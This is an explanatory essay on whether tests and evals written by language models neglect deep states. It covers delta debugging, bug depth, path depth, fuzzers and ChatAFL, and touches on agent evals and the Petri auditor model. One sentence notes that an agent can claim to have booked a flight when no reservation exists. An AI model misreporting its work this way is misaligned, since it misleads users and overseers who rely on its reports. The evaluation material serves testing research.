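# Do AI-Written Tests and Evaluations Favor States Reachable in Few Steps?

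## States, steps and tests written by language models

A software test runs a program in a chosen situation and checks whether it behaves correctly. Programmers used to write most tests by hand, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of them. Language models also write tests of other AI models, such as tasks to complete or conversations meant to provoke bad behavior. Some failures appear as soon as a system starts, while others appear only after a long chain of events. The question is whether language models mostly write tests for situations a system reaches in a few steps and neglect those that take many steps to reach.

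### An online order

A shop sells a lamp for $60 and a kettle for $40, and a customer wants both. The customer creates an order and pays for it, and the shop ships the two items in one parcel. The customer can then return the items one at a time, in either order, and the shop can refund whatever has come back since the last refund. Each of these events is a *step*. A *state* is everything about the system at a given moment that can affect what it does next. A *state graph* is a map whose points are states and whose arrows are the single steps between them.

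The graph for this order has twelve states. The table sorts them by *depth*, the fewest steps needed to reach a state from the start.

| Depth | States of the order |
|---|---|
| 0 | no order yet |
| 1 | created |
| 2 | paid |
| 3 | shipped |
| 4 | lamp returned; kettle returned |
| 5 | lamp refunded; kettle refunded; both returned, neither refunded |
| 6 | lamp refunded and kettle returned; kettle refunded and lamp returned; both refunded |

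Suppose the refund routine mistakenly pays out the total price of all returned items, without subtracting what the shop has already refunded. The customer returns the lamp and correctly gets $60, then returns the kettle and gets $100 instead of $40. To see the mistake, a tester has to create the order, pay, ship, return one item, refund it, return the other item and refund again, which makes seven steps. The sequence also matters. If the customer returns both items before the shop makes a single refund, the $100 payout is correct and the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

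Faults like this occur in real shops. Adobe's *ACSD-69311*, a patch notice for its shop software, describes an order for two products, priced at 100 and 200. When the shop refunds one product from the order page and then issues another refund from the invoice page, the second refund wrongly includes the full tax amount. Adobe lists eleven steps to reproduce the fault, some of which only set up prices and tax rules.

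Real shops also label orders, and one label can cover several states. Saleor's *Order Status*, a manual page for another shop system, maps nine order statuses and the steps between them. When a customer sends back another item from a "partially returned" order, the items still out change, but the status stays the same as long as something remains to return. Shops may track payment under separate labels. In Shopify's *How order statuses work*, an order counts as "partially refunded" whenever the customer has got back less than the full price, whether through one refund or several. A tester who mapped a shop by such labels alone would get a small graph in which the double refund does not appear separately.

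### What a test consists of

Most tests prepare a situation, act, and check the result. Bill Wake named this layout "Arrange, Act, Assert" in 2001 and later wrote it up in XP123's *3A*. A test of the first refund prepares a shipped order with the lamp returned, requests a refund, and checks that the shop paid $60. A test that catches the faulty second refund has the same layout but a longer preparation. Wake is wary of unit tests that act and check many times in a row, and would usually split them into several. He makes an exception where the aim is to follow a state as it accumulates, which is the aim when testing the double refund.

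In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply the same division to AI-written tests. They look for relevant input values that the preparation omits, program paths that the action does not exercise, and wrong results that the check would accept.

The checking part contains the *oracle*, which determines whether the observed behavior is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a function from a sequence of stimuli and responses to true or false. The definition includes the whole sequence because, as the double refund shows, a $100 payout can be right after one history and wrong after another. An oracle that only checks for crashes would pass the faulty shop, which overpays without crashing, so a test can reach a deep state and still miss the failure there.

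Tests also differ in how much of the system they check. A *unit test* checks a small piece of code, such as the refund routine by itself. An integration test checks how a few parts work together, and an end-to-end test runs the whole system. Google's *Testing Overview* gives a very rough target of 80 percent unit tests, 15 percent integration tests and 5 percent end-to-end tests. A narrow test can still be deep, because a unit test can call one small object twenty times in a row.

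*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines, branches or states that a set of tests exercises. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision. If the tests run 90 of 100 lines, line coverage is 90 percent. Google's engineers point out that this shows which lines ran, but not whether the results were good. Line coverage is also a poor measure of depth. The faulty refund routine has no separate branch for earlier refunds, so a test of the first refund runs every line of it. Testing the second refund, where the money goes missing, doesn't increase line coverage.

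*Mutation score* measures how many small, deliberately inserted faults a set of tests detects. A tool makes many altered copies of the program, called mutants. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the example of a condition "x equals y" that becomes "x does not equal y". A test "kills" a mutant when it fails on the altered copy. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them, and the score leaves them out:

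$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{mutants equivalent to the original}}$$

Mutation testing takes more computing than coverage does, but it comes closer to what a tester wants to know. *Ockhamareto* (2026) notes that coverage alone does not establish that a test meaningfully checked the behavior it ran. Mutation testing can also measure depth to some extent. Suppose the shop repairs its refund routine, which now takes the value of all returned items minus earlier refunds, and a tool changes the minus to a plus. On a first refund the earlier refunds are zero, so the mutant pays the correct $60 and survives. On the second refund it pays $160 instead of $40, so only a test that makes two refunds can kill it. But it is one mutant among many, and a set of tests that never makes a second refund could still score well by killing the others.

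A *mock* is a stand-in for a real component that returns whatever the test specifies. In *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly give the example of a shop that takes credit cards. It would be absurd to charge a real card in every test, so the test uses a mock card service and sets its answer to "payment failed" or "payment succeeded". Mocks make steps harder to count, because a test could mock the order's history to report an earlier refund of $60, and the refund routine would then reach the awkward case after a single call. How well this shortcut works depends on the mock's *fidelity*, Trenk and Bly's term for how closely a stand-in behaves like the real component. A mocked history may describe an order that the real shop could never produce, or leave out the detail that causes the failure.

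*Fuzzing* tests a program with many generated inputs instead of hand-picked ones. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes it as running the program repeatedly with such inputs, which may be malformed. A fuzzer testing the shop might send thousands of requests in random order, many of them senseless, such as a refund for an unpaid order.

### Tests of AI models

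An *eval* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the basic form as giving a model an input and applying grading logic to its output. The vocabulary corresponds fairly well to that of software testing. A *task* sets the inputs and the criteria for success, each attempt at it is a *trial*, and a *grader* serves as the oracle. A *benchmark task* is one item in a shared collection that people use to compare models. The simplest evals consist of one prompt and one response. Others test *agents*, which are models that act through software tools over many turns. The grader may then inspect what the agent changed as well as what it wrote, since an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

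In such tests a step is a conversation turn or a tool call. τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, has a model handle customer service for a simulated shop or airline. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes its structure in terms similar to those of the order example. The state combines the contents of the database with the user's side, such as who the user is and how far the dialogue has got. At each step the agent either calls a tool or writes to the user. The database tools respond in a fixed way, but another language model plays the user, so the same message can lead to different states on different runs. In the order example, a given step from a given state always leads to the same next state.

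Some tasks require many steps. In one task from Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a bank customer disputes a transaction. The agent may have to find the right policy across several documents and work out how provisional credit applies. It then has to block the card, file the dispute and credit the customer provisionally, in the correct order. Other tasks are shorter. Anthropic gives an example of a refund eval with three required tool calls (verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100, send a confirmation) and a limit of ten turns. Applied to the lamp and the kettle, that eval would normally test a first refund. Even if it started with an earlier refund already in place, its refund checks would accept the mistaken $100 because that refund is processed and within the cap.

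A *red-team prompt* is a message that tries to make a model do something its developer wants it to refuse. It can be a single blunt request or the last in a series of messages that slowly build up a pretext. An *auditor model* automates this kind of probing and other tests of behavior by questioning another model or simulating situations for it. A widely used example is Petri, which Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the current manual, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor starts from a short instruction, invents a user, writes the background instructions for the target model and converses with it for up to 30 turns by default. A third model then scores the transcript.

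Anthropic's list of the auditor's possible actions includes sending a message, inventing tools, making up the result of a tool call and rolling the conversation back. A made-up tool result works much like a mock. For example, the auditor can make the shop's database show the target model that a customer has already had a refund, without having to simulate that refund. Rolling back lets the auditor return to an earlier state and take a different step from there.

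### Shallow compared with what?

Whether a set of tests favors shallow states depends on the *baseline* it is compared with. Suppose a language model writes five tests for the shop: create an order, pay for it, ship it, return the lamp, and refund the lamp. Together the tests visit six of the twelve states, counting the empty start, and only one of the six is at depth 5 or more.

Measured against all reachable states, that is shallow, because half of the twelve states lie at depth 5 or 6. But this baseline quickly becomes stricter as parcels grow. If the parcel held ten items instead of two, each kept, returned or refunded, a shipped order would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states, and the customer would have sent back fewer than three items in only 201 of them. Almost any practical set of tests would look shallow against all reachable states, whoever wrote it, so a shallow result is little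 evidence about language models in particular.

A less demanding standard is to compare the model's tests with another author's. A programmer who also has time for five tests might check a valid address, an invalid address, a working card, an expired card and a shipment. None of these tests goes past depth 3, so the model's set, which reaches depth 5, is deeper. This comparison bears most directly on whether AI authorship makes a difference, provided that both authors test the same program with roughly the same number of tests.

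The remaining baseline is where the failures occur. Suppose the shop knows of ten faults, nine that appear when a customer creates or pays for an order and one in the second refund. Three of the model's five tests go beyond payment, but only one of the ten faults does, so by this count the tests are, if anything, deeper than the failures warrant, though they still miss the second refund. If that one fault costs the shop more than the other nine together, weighting the count by cost gives the opposite result, and the same five tests are too shallow. The shop's list may also be misleading, since it contains only faults that somebody has already found.

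## What depth is, and how it differs from length, rarity and difficulty

Depth is easy to count in the online order because its state graph has only twelve states. Most systems are far too large to map this way. Researchers who study long chains of events therefore often count something else, such as how many steps of a failing test are needed to make it fail, or how many calls use the result of an earlier call. They may also call this count "depth", and two such counts can differ for the same test.

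Depth is also easy to confuse with length, rarity and difficulty. *Length* is the number of steps a test actually takes. *Rarity* is how seldom a given user would reach the state, and *difficulty* is how often the system fails once it is there. Deep states often need long tests and are often rare, but there are many exceptions.

### The shortest path from the start

The plainest measure is the one in the table for the online order, the distance from the start state $s_0$:

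$$d(s) = \min\{k : \text{some sequence of } k \text{ steps leads from } s_0 \text{ to } s\}$$

If no sequence leads to a state, its distance is infinite. For a graph of manageable size, a program can find all the distances by breadth-first search. It puts the start at level 0, follows every arrow out of it and puts the states it finds at level 1. It then repeats this from each new level, skipping states it has already seen. A state's depth is the level at which it first appears.

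Rubik's Cube is a state graph of about 43 quintillion positions whose depths people have largely worked out. Infinitely many move sequences lead to each position, so *Twenty-Five Moves Suffice for Rubik's Cube* (2008) defines a position's distance as the length of the shortest such sequence. *God's Number is 20* reports a July 2010 proof by Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues that no position is more than 20 moves from the solved cube, if any twist of one face counts as a move. A thousand twists make a sequence of length 1,000, but the resulting position has a depth of at most 20.

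The cube also shows how depth differs from rarity. By the group's estimates, about 29 quintillion positions lie at depth 18 and only about 490 million at depth 20, so a long random scramble often ends at depth 18 and almost never at depth 20. But each individual position is about equally likely after such a scramble, so the solved cube, at depth 0, is about as rare as any particular position at depth 20.

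Breadth-first search fails when there are too many states to list, but a tester can still get an upper bound on a state's depth. If a test reaches a state in 30 steps, that state's depth is at most 30. Removing unnecessary steps from the test lowers that bound.

### What remains after removing unnecessary steps

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe a procedure called *delta debugging* that shortens a failing test automatically. Applied to a list of steps, it works as follows:

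1. Split the steps into two parts and run each part by itself. If one part still produces the failure, keep only that part and start again.
2. Otherwise, run the test with one part left out at a time. If the failure still occurs, discard the part left out and continue with the remaining parts.
3. If neither helps, double the number of parts, up to one step per part, and try again. Stop when every part is a single step and the failure needs all of them.

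Some runs are unresolved, which means they neither work properly nor produce the failure. For example, the shop might refuse a refund because the customer hasn't returned anything. The procedure doesn't count these runs as failures.

Suppose a test starts with a shipped order and takes eight steps: (1) return the lamp, (2) refund, (3) view the order, (4) change the phone number, (5) join the mailing list, (6) leave the mailing list, (7) return the kettle, (8) refund. In the faulty shop, step 8 refunds $100 instead of $40.

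| Parts | Steps run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–4; 5–8 | The shop correctly pays $60 and $40 |
| 4 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | No wrong payment |
| 4 | 3–8 | The shop correctly pays $40 |
| 4 | 1–2 and 5–8 | $100, so steps 3 and 4 can go |
| 3 | 1–2 and 7–8 | $100, so steps 5 and 6 can go |
| 4 | 1, 2, 7 and 8 singly, then three at a time | No wrong payment, so the procedure stops |

This takes 17 different runs. The four remaining steps, plus creating, paying for and shipping the order, are the seven steps needed to see the double refund. In the worst case, a test with $m$ steps takes $m^2 + 3m$ runs, or 88 for eight steps.

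The procedure guarantees that removing any single remaining step would make the failure disappear, but it doesn't guarantee the shortest possible test. Suppose a test also puts the order on hold and later releases it. Without the release, the shop blocks the refund, and without the hold, the release produces an error. The test would still fail in the same way with both steps removed, but a procedure that tries removing them separately keeps them. Groce, Alipour and colleagues (2015) warn in *Cause reduction* that a test reduced in this way can be much larger than the smallest one.

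Even so, the reduction can be large. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a user's report that the Mozilla browser crashed after they printed a page to a file with altered margins, then did the same again. The recorded session contained 95 mouse and keyboard actions. After 82 runs, three were left: opening the print dialog with a keyboard shortcut, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. Neither the altered margins nor the second printing was necessary to cause the crash.

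The size of a reduced input depends on what counts as the same failure. When Zeller reduced random inputs that crashed FLEX, a tool for building text scanners, they shrank to 2,121 characters if any crash counted, but only to 6,749 if the crash had to happen at the same point in the program. A reduction that accepts any crash can make a failure look shallow by replacing it with one that is easier to trigger.

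Most tests pass, so a measure that applied only to failures would be of little use for judging a whole collection. Groce and colleagues remove that restriction by letting the tester choose any effect to preserve, such as the lines of code a test covers. To measure depth, the tester would choose reaching a particular state as the effect. They also report a case where short tests were not a good substitute for shallow ones. A set of reduced tests for a NASA file system covered close to 85 percent of the program's statements in under a minute. But each test concentrated on the corner case behind an old failure, and the set sometimes missed very shallow faults that a little random testing would have found.

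### How many events have to happen in order

Some failures depend on the order of events more than on their number. Many programs run several *threads*, sequences of instructions that take turns, and the order of those turns can change from run to run. Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012), in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, calculate that two threads of 100 instructions each can interleave in about 10⁵⁹ ways, each of which is called a *schedule*.

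Only a few instructions usually matter to a given fault, however. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), define the depth of a fault as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it:

$$\text{bug depth} = \min\{|C| : \text{every schedule that obeys the constraints } C \text{ triggers the fault}\}$$

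If a program crashes whenever one thread uses an object before another has created it, the fault has bug depth 1. A fault of bug depth 2 can occur when two workers in the shop's software, A and B, handle the same returned lamp. Each checks that nobody has refunded it, pays $60 and records the refund. The shop pays twice if A checks before B records and B checks before A records.

Burckhardt and colleagues also built a scheduler that looks for such faults. It needs the number of threads $n$, the maximum number of steps $k$ and the target bug depth $d$.

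1. It ranks the threads in a random order of priority.
2. It picks $d-1$ of the $k$ steps at random as change points.
3. It always runs the highest-ranked thread that isn't waiting for something. When it reaches a change point, it moves the current thread below all the threads that still have their original rank.

They prove that one run finds a given fault of depth $d$ with probability

$$P \ge \frac{1}{n \cdot k^{d-1}}$$

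At depth 1 there are no change points. If one instruction has to run before another, it is enough for the thread containing the later instruction to have the lowest rank, which happens with probability $1/n$. Each further constraint can require a change point at one particular step, and the chance of that is $1/k$. With two threads and 1,000 steps, the bounds are:

| Bug depth | Probability per run is at least |
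|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2,000 |
| 3 | 1/2,000,000 |

These are lower bounds, and the actual chance can be much higher. For the two refund workers, the change point has to come after the first worker checks and before it records. If 50 of the 1,000 steps fall in that gap, the chance is 1 in 20, whichever worker goes first. In an experiment with the compression program Pbzip2, the guaranteed probability was 0.0001, but the scheduler found the fault in about 70 percent of a million runs. Running the program a million times under heavy load never triggered it.

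The scheduler is still in use, including as an option in *Fray* (2025), a testing tool for Java programs. *REINS* (2026) compares it with a newer scheduler guided by an AI agent's guesses about where faults lie. On 52 programs with one fault each, the agent-guided scheduler found 48 faults, the older one found 44 when set to depth 3 and 43 when set to depth 10, and choosing threads at random found 35.

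Bug depth does not measure how far a fault lies from the start. Burckhardt and colleagues take the program's input as given and vary only the order in which threads run. A fault might depend on a single ordering constraint between two threads, but occur only after a customer's order has gone through six steps. The state would be deep even though the bug depth is 1. The original double refund has no bug depth because it pays $100 under every schedule. A finding that most faults have small bug depth, which a later section examines, would therefore not show that short tests are enough.

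Random scheduling can miss a particular ordering by chance. A tester can rule this out with a *hitting family*, a set of schedules that covers every possible ordering of every group of $d$ events (Chistikov, Majumdar and Niksic, 2016, *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs*). Chistikov and colleagues measure depth by counting events instead of constraints, so a fault that needs one event to precede another has depth 2 by their definition and depth 1 by that of Burckhardt and colleagues.

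One of their examples adapts easily to the shop. An order goes through five events in a fixed sequence (create, pay, ship, return, refund), and the tax rate changes once. The change can fall in six places, so there are six schedules. The schedule where the change comes first and the one where it comes last form a hitting family for $d = 2$, because together they put the change both before and after every other event. They would still miss a fault that occurs only when the rate changes between payment and shipping, since that involves three events. For $d = 3$ the tester needs all six schedules.

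The reduction is larger when the events can happen in more orders. Ten unrelated events can happen in 3,628,800 orders, but for $d = 2$ any one order and its reverse are enough. For $d = 3$, 720 schedules are enough, one for each ordered choice of three events, and Chistikov and colleagues show how to construct much smaller families of schedules when there are many events.

### The longest chain of calls

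When an AI agent calls tools, one call often uses the result of another. Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, measure the longest chain in which each call's output serves as input to the next. They call this *path depth*. It follows from giving each call $c$ a number:

$$h(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \text{ uses no other call's output} \\ 1 + \max h(p) & \text{over all calls } p \text{ whose output } c \text{ uses} \end{cases}$$

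The path depth is the largest of these numbers. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example with four calls, in which the third uses the outputs of the first two and the fourth uses the output of the third. In the shop, an agent might look up the value of the returned items, look up earlier refunds, subtract, and pay the difference. These four calls have a path depth of only 2 because the two lookups don't depend on each other.

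Counting calls can therefore rank benchmarks differently from measuring chains. Huang and colleagues examined part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark, and found an average of 2.50 calls per task but a path depth of zero. DS-1000, a data science benchmark, averages fewer calls (2.07) but has a greater path depth (0.37).

Path depth is also related to difficulty but distinct from it. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) generate artificial tasks in which they can set the number of required calls and the length of the longest chain separately. With the number of calls fixed at ten, GPT-5's success rate fell from near 90 percent at depth 1 to under 30 percent at depths 4 to 8, so length alone can't explain the drop. But success rose slightly at depth 9, where the ten calls form a single chain, so the deepest tasks were not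 the hardest. In another experiment, reminding the model of earlier results at each step raised its success rate from 62.5 to 81.3 percent without changing the depth of the tasks.

Path depth follows only inputs and outputs, so it misses the history stored in the shop's database. Suppose each event in the double refund is a call, and creating the order returns an order number that all the later calls use. The later calls pass nothing else to one another, so the path depth is 1, even though the history in the database causes the failure.

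### Rarity for a stated user

Rarity needs a reference user, because a state that customers almost never reach may be routine for someone else. If a stated user $u$ has probability $P_u(s)$ of reaching state $s$ within a stated number of steps, the rarity of the state is

$$R_u(s) = -\log_2 P_u(s)$$

Rarity is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. If only one route leads to a state, the state's rarity is the sum of the bits for each step. When every step on that route has a probability of one half, rarity in bits equals depth in steps. A step that is certain to happen adds nothing to rarity, and a one-in-a-thousand step adds about ten bits.

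Suppose one customer in 32 gets a refund for either the lamp or the kettle and later returns the other. For customers, that state has a rarity of 5 bits. Now suppose a program sends six requests, choosing each at random from twenty kinds, one of which returns the lamp and another the kettle. Two of the 20⁶ possible sequences reach the state, because either item can be returned first, so the program's chance is 1 in 32 million. That is a rarity of about 25 bits, although the state's depth is six in both cases.

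Faults in multithreaded programs can show the same gap. Burckhardt and colleagues describe a fault with a bug depth of 1 that appears only if one thread finishes before the other begins. If the first thread takes 20 steps, a scheduler that flips a coin at every step has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, or 20 bits. Their own scheduler finds it half the time, or 1 bit.

### Hard cases

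A test's length alone doesn't show how deep it is. A test that logs in a hundred times is long but normally shallow. If each login after the first leaves the system unchanged, the shortest path to the final state is one step, and delta debugging would remove the other 99 logins. But suppose the server leaks some memory at each login and crashes at the hundredth. The amount of free memory affects what the system does next, so it is part of the state, and the crash takes a hundred steps to reach.

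Passing a null value, which programmers use to mean "nothing here", to the refund routine takes one step. A customer using the shop's web page may never send one, so the test is unusual only in how rare its input is. If a study finds that AI-written tests never try null, the tests may have a *happy-path bias*, a preference for ordinary inputs and expected outcomes, but the finding doesn't show that they avoid deep states.

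A hard mathematics question with a single answer is also one step, because the test consists of one question and a check of the answer. The model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, but these don't add steps, since counting them would measure how the model works instead of the test's depth. None of the five measures captures the question's difficulty, including rarity, which depends on how often people ask it. Difficulty needs its own number, such as the share of attempts that a specified model gets wrong.

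A short test can also reach a deep state if it starts from a restored snapshot or a mock. For example, a tester might load a saved order with the lamp refunded and the kettle returned, and then request the second refund. The saved order is at depth 6 in the usual state graph, but at depth 1 if loading counts as a step. Delta debugging that treats the snapshot as fixed would keep only the refund request. To credit such a test with reaching a deep state, the tester has to measure the shortest path from the ordinary start, using only steps that real users can take. This also identifies impossible states. If a mock reports a refund that the real shop could never have made, no path leads to that state and its depth is infinite.

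Long conversations are harder to classify because their depth depends on what the state includes. Suppose a user chats with a shop's AI assistant about the weather for 60 turns and then asks for a refund. If the state consists of the order database and the user's current request, the refund request is one step from the start, because the chat didn't change any orders. But a language model's answer can depend on the whole conversation, and if the state includes every word, no shorter conversation leads to the same state.

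Delta debugging can help decide which description to use. The tester deletes parts of the chat and checks whether the behavior remains. Each shortened conversation is run several times because the model's answers vary. If the assistant makes the same mistake without the small talk, the failure is shallow. If it makes the mistake only after about 60 turns of any content, the failure needs a long conversation, though no particular turn matters.

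### What counts as a state, and as a step

Leaving details out of the state can make a system look shallower, and never deeper. If a tester groups states under labels, every path through the original graph becomes a path through the labels, so for a label $\ell(s)$

$$d(\ell(s)) \le d(s)$$

Suppose the shop's label "everything returned, refund due" covers both the order with two unrefunded items, at depth 5, and the orders with one item already refunded, at depth 6. The label then has depth 5, and a tester can tick it off without a second refund. Including too many details causes a different problem. If the state includes the time of day, two identical orders placed a second apart count as different states, and a test seems to reach a new state whenever the time changes.

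Depth also depends on what counts as one step. Some cube enthusiasts count a half-turn of a face as two moves instead of one. Rokicki and Davidson proved in 2014 that this raises the greatest depth from 20 to 26 (*God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*). It also changes which positions are deepest. When a half-turn counts as one move, hundreds of millions of positions are at the maximum depth, but when it counts as two, only one position and its rotations are known to be.

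The number of steps needed to reach a state in software depends on what counts as a step. Creating and paying for an order may take two calls, a dozen clicks or one call to a helper function that does both. In a test of an AI agent, one conversation turn can contain several tool calls. Counting a language model's tests in tool calls and a programmer's tests in clicks would make the programmer's look deeper even if both sets reached the same states.

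## Random testing and fuzzing: why deep states are hard to reach, and what language models add

Even without a language model, a program that tests software by picking steps at random visits shallow states constantly and almost never reaches deep ones. People who build random testers have worked on this problem for decades, and many of their remedies save progress so that the tester doesn't start from the beginning each time. Several of these tools now use language models, so researchers can compare the models' choices with the random ones they replace.

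### The odds of a blind run

Suppose a state lies $d$ steps from the start. Each step offers $b$ possible actions, only one of them is right, and any wrong action spoils the run. A tester that picks blindly reaches the state with probability

$$P = \left(\frac{1}{b}\right)^d = b^{-d}$$

With four actions and ten steps, the chance is about one in a million. Every further step divides that chance by four, so a tester with four times as much computing power gets only one step further. The guarantee that Burckhardt and colleagues proved for their thread scheduler shrinks in the same way with each additional constraint.

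A generator with some information about the system picks the right action more often than a random one. If it picks the right action with probability $p$ at every step, it gets all $d$ steps right with probability $p^d$.

| Chance of the right action | Success at 10 steps | Success at 50 steps | Depth that a million runs reach once on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10³⁰ | 10 |
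| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 131 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 1,375 |

Better choices make much deeper states reachable, but the chance of success still falls with every step. How much this matters depends on the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, a fuzzer can easily make the 200 or so attempts it needs, but a language model that writes five tests and stops will probably fail.

The last row of the table also shows how much checking helps. Suppose a generator gets each step right 90 percent of the time, but can recognize a wrong step, go back and try once more. A step now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time, so the success rate at 50 steps rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. This assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, but a language model may repeat its mistake.

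### Why longer tests can help

The formula underestimates a random tester's chances when the system rejects a wrong action and carries on. Suppose a tester of the faulty shop picks at random among six actions (create, pay, ship, return the lamp, return the kettle, refund), and the shop ignores any that doesn't apply. In a seven-step run, every step has to be right, and the tester finds the double refund about once in 140,000 runs. In a 100-step run, the tester only needs to pick each right action eventually, which takes 36 steps on average. It finds the fault in about half of these runs and misses it in the other half because it returns both items before the first refund. With a million steps in total, seven-step runs would find the fault about once and 100-step runs about 5,000 times.

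What drives the decay is therefore the number of fatal mistakes. If one action is right, $f$ actions ruin the run and the rest do nothing, a run of unlimited length succeeds with probability

$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1+f}\right)^d$$

Over ten steps, with three fatal actions at each step, the tester has the original one-in-a-million chance of reaching the end. With one fatal action at each step, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and with none, the tester always gets there eventually.

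Andrews, Groce and colleagues, in *Random Test Run Length and Effectiveness* (2008), found that test length has a dramatic effect on how well random testing works, including on flight software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They also note that long failing tests take more work to debug or shorten. Arcuri, in *Longer is Better* (2010), found that longer sequences of calls made it trivial to cover the branches of some benchmark programs that testers had considered difficult. Both studies varied length and looked at failures or branches, so they bear on depth only indirectly. A long random test has more chances to reach a deep state, but it may also spend all its steps near the starting state.

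Deep states are hard to reach at random when some actions undo the effect of others. A stack, for example, is a list in which a program adds and removes items at the same end. Suppose a stack has room for 100 items and a fault appears only when it is full. A test that only adds items fills it in 100 calls. Random calls take about 10,000 on average if additions and removals are equally likely, and about 8 × 10³⁰ if removals are twice as likely as additions.

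*Swarm Testing* (Groce, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) uses a stack like this to explain its method, which leaves out whole features at random. Each batch of tests gets its own selection of allowed actions. If a coin flip decides whether to include each action, a quarter of the batches would add items to the stack and never remove any. In a week of testing C compilers, the method produced 42 percent more distinct crashes than a random tester with settings carefully tuned by experts. It is less suited to faults that need many different actions. The double refund needs all six, and with coin flips only one batch in 64 would include them all.

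### How fuzzers save their progress

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of a program each input runs. It keeps any input that reaches new code and alters the kept inputs to create new ones. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, write that this feedback lets a fuzzer "gradually reach deeper into the code". If every right step in the example with four actions runs some new code, the fuzzer needs about four attempts per step, so ten steps take about 40 attempts instead of a million.

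This works only while the fuzzer can detect progress. If only every fifth step runs new code, the fuzzer has to get five steps right in a single attempt, then do the same for the next five, which takes about 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 attempts. The number of attempts therefore depends less on the depth of the state than on the longest stretch without detectable progress. The shop's second refund runs the same lines as the first, so a fuzzer that tracked only new lines would miss it. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, also counts how often each branch runs, so it could distinguish two refunds from one.

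Saved inputs can also concentrate on the same paths through a program. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury observe that most of a fuzzer's tests follow just a few of them. Their 2016 fuzzer, AFLFast, generates more tests from inputs whose paths few earlier tests have taken, and it explores significantly more paths with the same number of tests. Rare paths aren't always long, so this method corrects a bias toward common behavior but favors deep paths only when they are also rare.

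Servers raise a further difficulty, because a client often has to send several messages in the right order before anything interesting happens. AFLNet, a fuzzer from 2020, therefore treats a whole sequence of messages as one input. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *APFuzz*, and other researchers who build on AFLNet describe its main loop:

1. Choose a server state that earlier sequences have reached, with a preference for rarely visited states and for those that have led to discoveries before.
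2. Take a saved sequence that reaches this state and leave its opening messages unchanged.
3. Alter the messages that follow, for example by inserting, deleting or repeating some, and send the result to the server.
4. Keep the new sequence if it reaches new code, a new state or a new transition between states.

Keeping the opening unchanged makes deep states easier to reach, because the fuzzer only has to guess the next few messages. It still has to restart the server and resend the opening for each run. In tests by Wang and colleagues, AFLNet completed about eight runs per second on the streaming server Live555. At that speed, a blind search for the one-in-a-million sequence would take about a day and a half. Some newer fuzzers save time by restoring a snapshot of the server instead of replaying the opening.

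AFLNet identifies states by the server's response codes, but one code can cover several states. In HTTP, servers return code 200 for many different successful requests. A fuzzer that relies only on the code may therefore discard a sequence that has just reached a new, deeper state.

### The cost of each further fault

Even with these methods, finding more faults soon takes a lot of computing time. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two leading fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, they could find the same faults about twice as fast, but each additional vulnerability took exponentially more time than the last. They compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few new cards come easily and later ones take longer and longer.

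The reach calculation shows one way this could happen. If a program has one fault at each depth and a blind tester has four actions to choose from at each step, a million runs find about ten faults, and each further fault takes four times as many runs. But the study measured time rather than steps, so it shows that a fuzzer rarely finds the remaining faults, not that they are deep.

### A language model inside a protocol fuzzer

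Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, in *Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing*, describe ChatAFL, a version of AFLNet from 2024 that consults GPT-3.5. The rest of the fuzzer stayed the same, so they attribute any difference from AFLNet to the language model's help. They first tried the model on RTSP, a protocol that clients use to start, pause and stop a media stream. It has three tasks:

1. Before the fuzzing starts, the model writes a template for each type of message, so that the fuzzer can change values without breaking the format. For nine of RTSP's ten message types, the templates matched the specification in every answer.
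2. The model adds message types that are missing from the recorded sequences AFLNet starts with. Those for Live555 contained only four of the ten types. When the model inserted 100 messages, it put 99 of them where the protocol allows them.
3. When 512 sequences in a row have found nothing new, the fuzzer shows the model the conversation so far and asks for a message that would change the server's state. In the trial, 69 to 89 percent of the suggestions were of a type that does so, depending on the state. A random choice among the ten types would manage 20 to 30 percent.

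ChatAFL was then compared with AFLNet on six servers, in ten runs of 24 hours each. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later on eight servers, with five runs each. The table shows how far ChatAFL was ahead of or behind AFLNet. For the later study, the figures for transitions and states are averages of the per-server results.

| What the study counted | Meng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
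|---|---|---|
| Transitions between states | +47.6% | +35% |
| States | +29.6% | +5% |
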